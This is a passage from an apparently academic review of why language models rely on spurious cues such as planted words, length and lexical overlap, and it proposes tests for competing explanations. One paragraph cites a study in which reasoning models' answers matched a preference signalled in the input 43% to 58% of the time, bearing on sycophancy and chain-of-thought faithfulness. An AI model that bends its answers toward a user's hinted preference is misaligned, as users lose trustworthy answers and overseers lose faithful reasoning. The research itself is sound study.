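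Models also make little use of some strong correlations, which fits the learning view. In the emotions data, the country-or-city cue predicted the label as well as "honestly" did. Reversing it lowered the three Llama models' scores by between 1 and 2 points, while reversing "honestly" lowered them by between 11 and 32. Neither cue has anything to do with the emotion, and Zhou and colleagues planted both on the same schedule, so neither a difference in kind nor the data can explain the gap.

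Yet BERT lost 43 points to the country-or-city cue and 48 to "honestly", so it used both. Explaining differences like this one, and those between identical runs, requires a version of the learning view in which availability depends on the model and training can reach several different solutions. The other two views do little to explain them. But the explanation is incomplete until someone can measure in advance that the country-or-city cue is less available to Llama than to BERT.

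Many general cues, such as length, are associated with different labels in different datasets. Surface patterns vary even within one preference benchmark examined in *UNMASK*, where 195 patterns distinguished preferred from rejected answers in one subset, four did in the mathematics subset, and three did in the subset on factual accuracy. One of the 195 was the presence of a Harry Potter house name, which presumably comes from a particular question. Data collection explains such associations, and the learning view explains why models readily pick up features like length. A tree like the one in *ShortcutLens* could represent the general feature as the parent and its associations in each dataset as children.

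Finally, social cues may persist while lexical ones weaken, as the results for BERT and RoBERTa hinted. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the answers of 15 reasoning models matched a preference signalled in the input 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. We can't tell from these percentages how much the models relied on the cue without knowing how often their answers would have matched anyway.

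The trend is uncertain because nobody has tracked both kinds of cue across a series of models using the same measure. If it is real, it probably arises because pretraining text contains the social correlations but not the link between overlap and a label called "entailment". This explanation combines the learning view with a broader version of the data view, in which the correlations come from ordinary writing rather than a set of instructions.

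### Results that would count against each view

If changing the instructions left the cues unchanged, that would count against the data-collection view. Proebsting and Poliak changed the writers of SNLI-style data but kept the instructions, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis have since varied the instructions. In the later study, two language models wrote hypotheses for recent Wikipedia sentences. For one set, the models received MNLI's instructions, with MNLI pairs as examples. For the other, they received instructions that ruled out well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After 14 volunteers checked the labels, 168 items remained in the first set and 148 in the second.

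They then removed the nouns and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each of eight other language models kept:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean and s_pert are accuracy before and after the removal, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. For example, OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on intact MNLI pairs and had an R of 70, so it still scored about 72.5% with the nouns removed.

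All eight models kept more of their advantage on the items written in MNLI's style. The pattern reversed when the function words, which include many of the known cues, were removed instead. Existing datasets show the same contrast. Systems that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the contrast. The researchers found over 70% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds in the OLMo models' pretraining data, but only 21% of those from MNLI.

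The view passed this test, but it was an easy test, because instructions that forbid a cue should reduce it. A harder test would give several groups of people ordinary instructions with different sample answers. If each group produced the same cues with similar odds ratios, the cues would have to come from the task or the language. The country-or-city cue already contradicts a stronger version of the view, in which models rely on cues in proportion to how predictive they are.

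The learning view would fail if the full study found that one pretrained model's order of preference among equally predictive cues varied more between datasets than between runs. There would then be no general preference for the learning view to explain. It would also weaken the view if measurements of availability made in advance failed to predict the order.

Shinoda and colleagues' results already contain one small mismatch of this kind. They measured the description length of SQuAD examples that only one shortcut could solve. For RoBERTa, the length was 3.73 thousand bits when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question and 4.22 thousand when it was in the first sentence. By that measure, the similar-sentence shortcut should be easier to learn, but RoBERTa preferred the first-sentence one. For BERT on SQuAD, and for both models on Natural Questions, the first-sentence shortcut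 had the shorter description, as the view predicts.

The view that spurious features differ in kind rests on their having different roles in the task, so the best test keeps a feature the same and changes its role. Joshi and colleagues did this with a small network that read numbers, and researchers could repeat it with a pretrained language model and a real word. If debiasing made the word equally hard to extract whether or not the task needed it, the view would lose its clearest support. The view would also be weaker if a comparison of enough datasets, built in different ways, showed that necessary features recur no more widely than irrelevant ones.

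Even if each view passed its own test, together they might not form a unified account. A unified account would need one rule that predicts how much a model relies on a cue from properties researchers can measure beforehand, such as the cue's odds ratio, how easily the model can extract it compared with the intended feature, and the share of training examples that contradict it. Researchers could fit the rule to lexical cues in three datasets and use it to predict reliance on social cues in a fourth. If the predictions were accurate, the two families would follow the same rule, though researchers would still have to disable components to test whether both use the same parts of the network. If group names consistently misled models more than equally predictive and extractable words did, the account would need a separate term for social cues, and the mechanism would not be fully shared.
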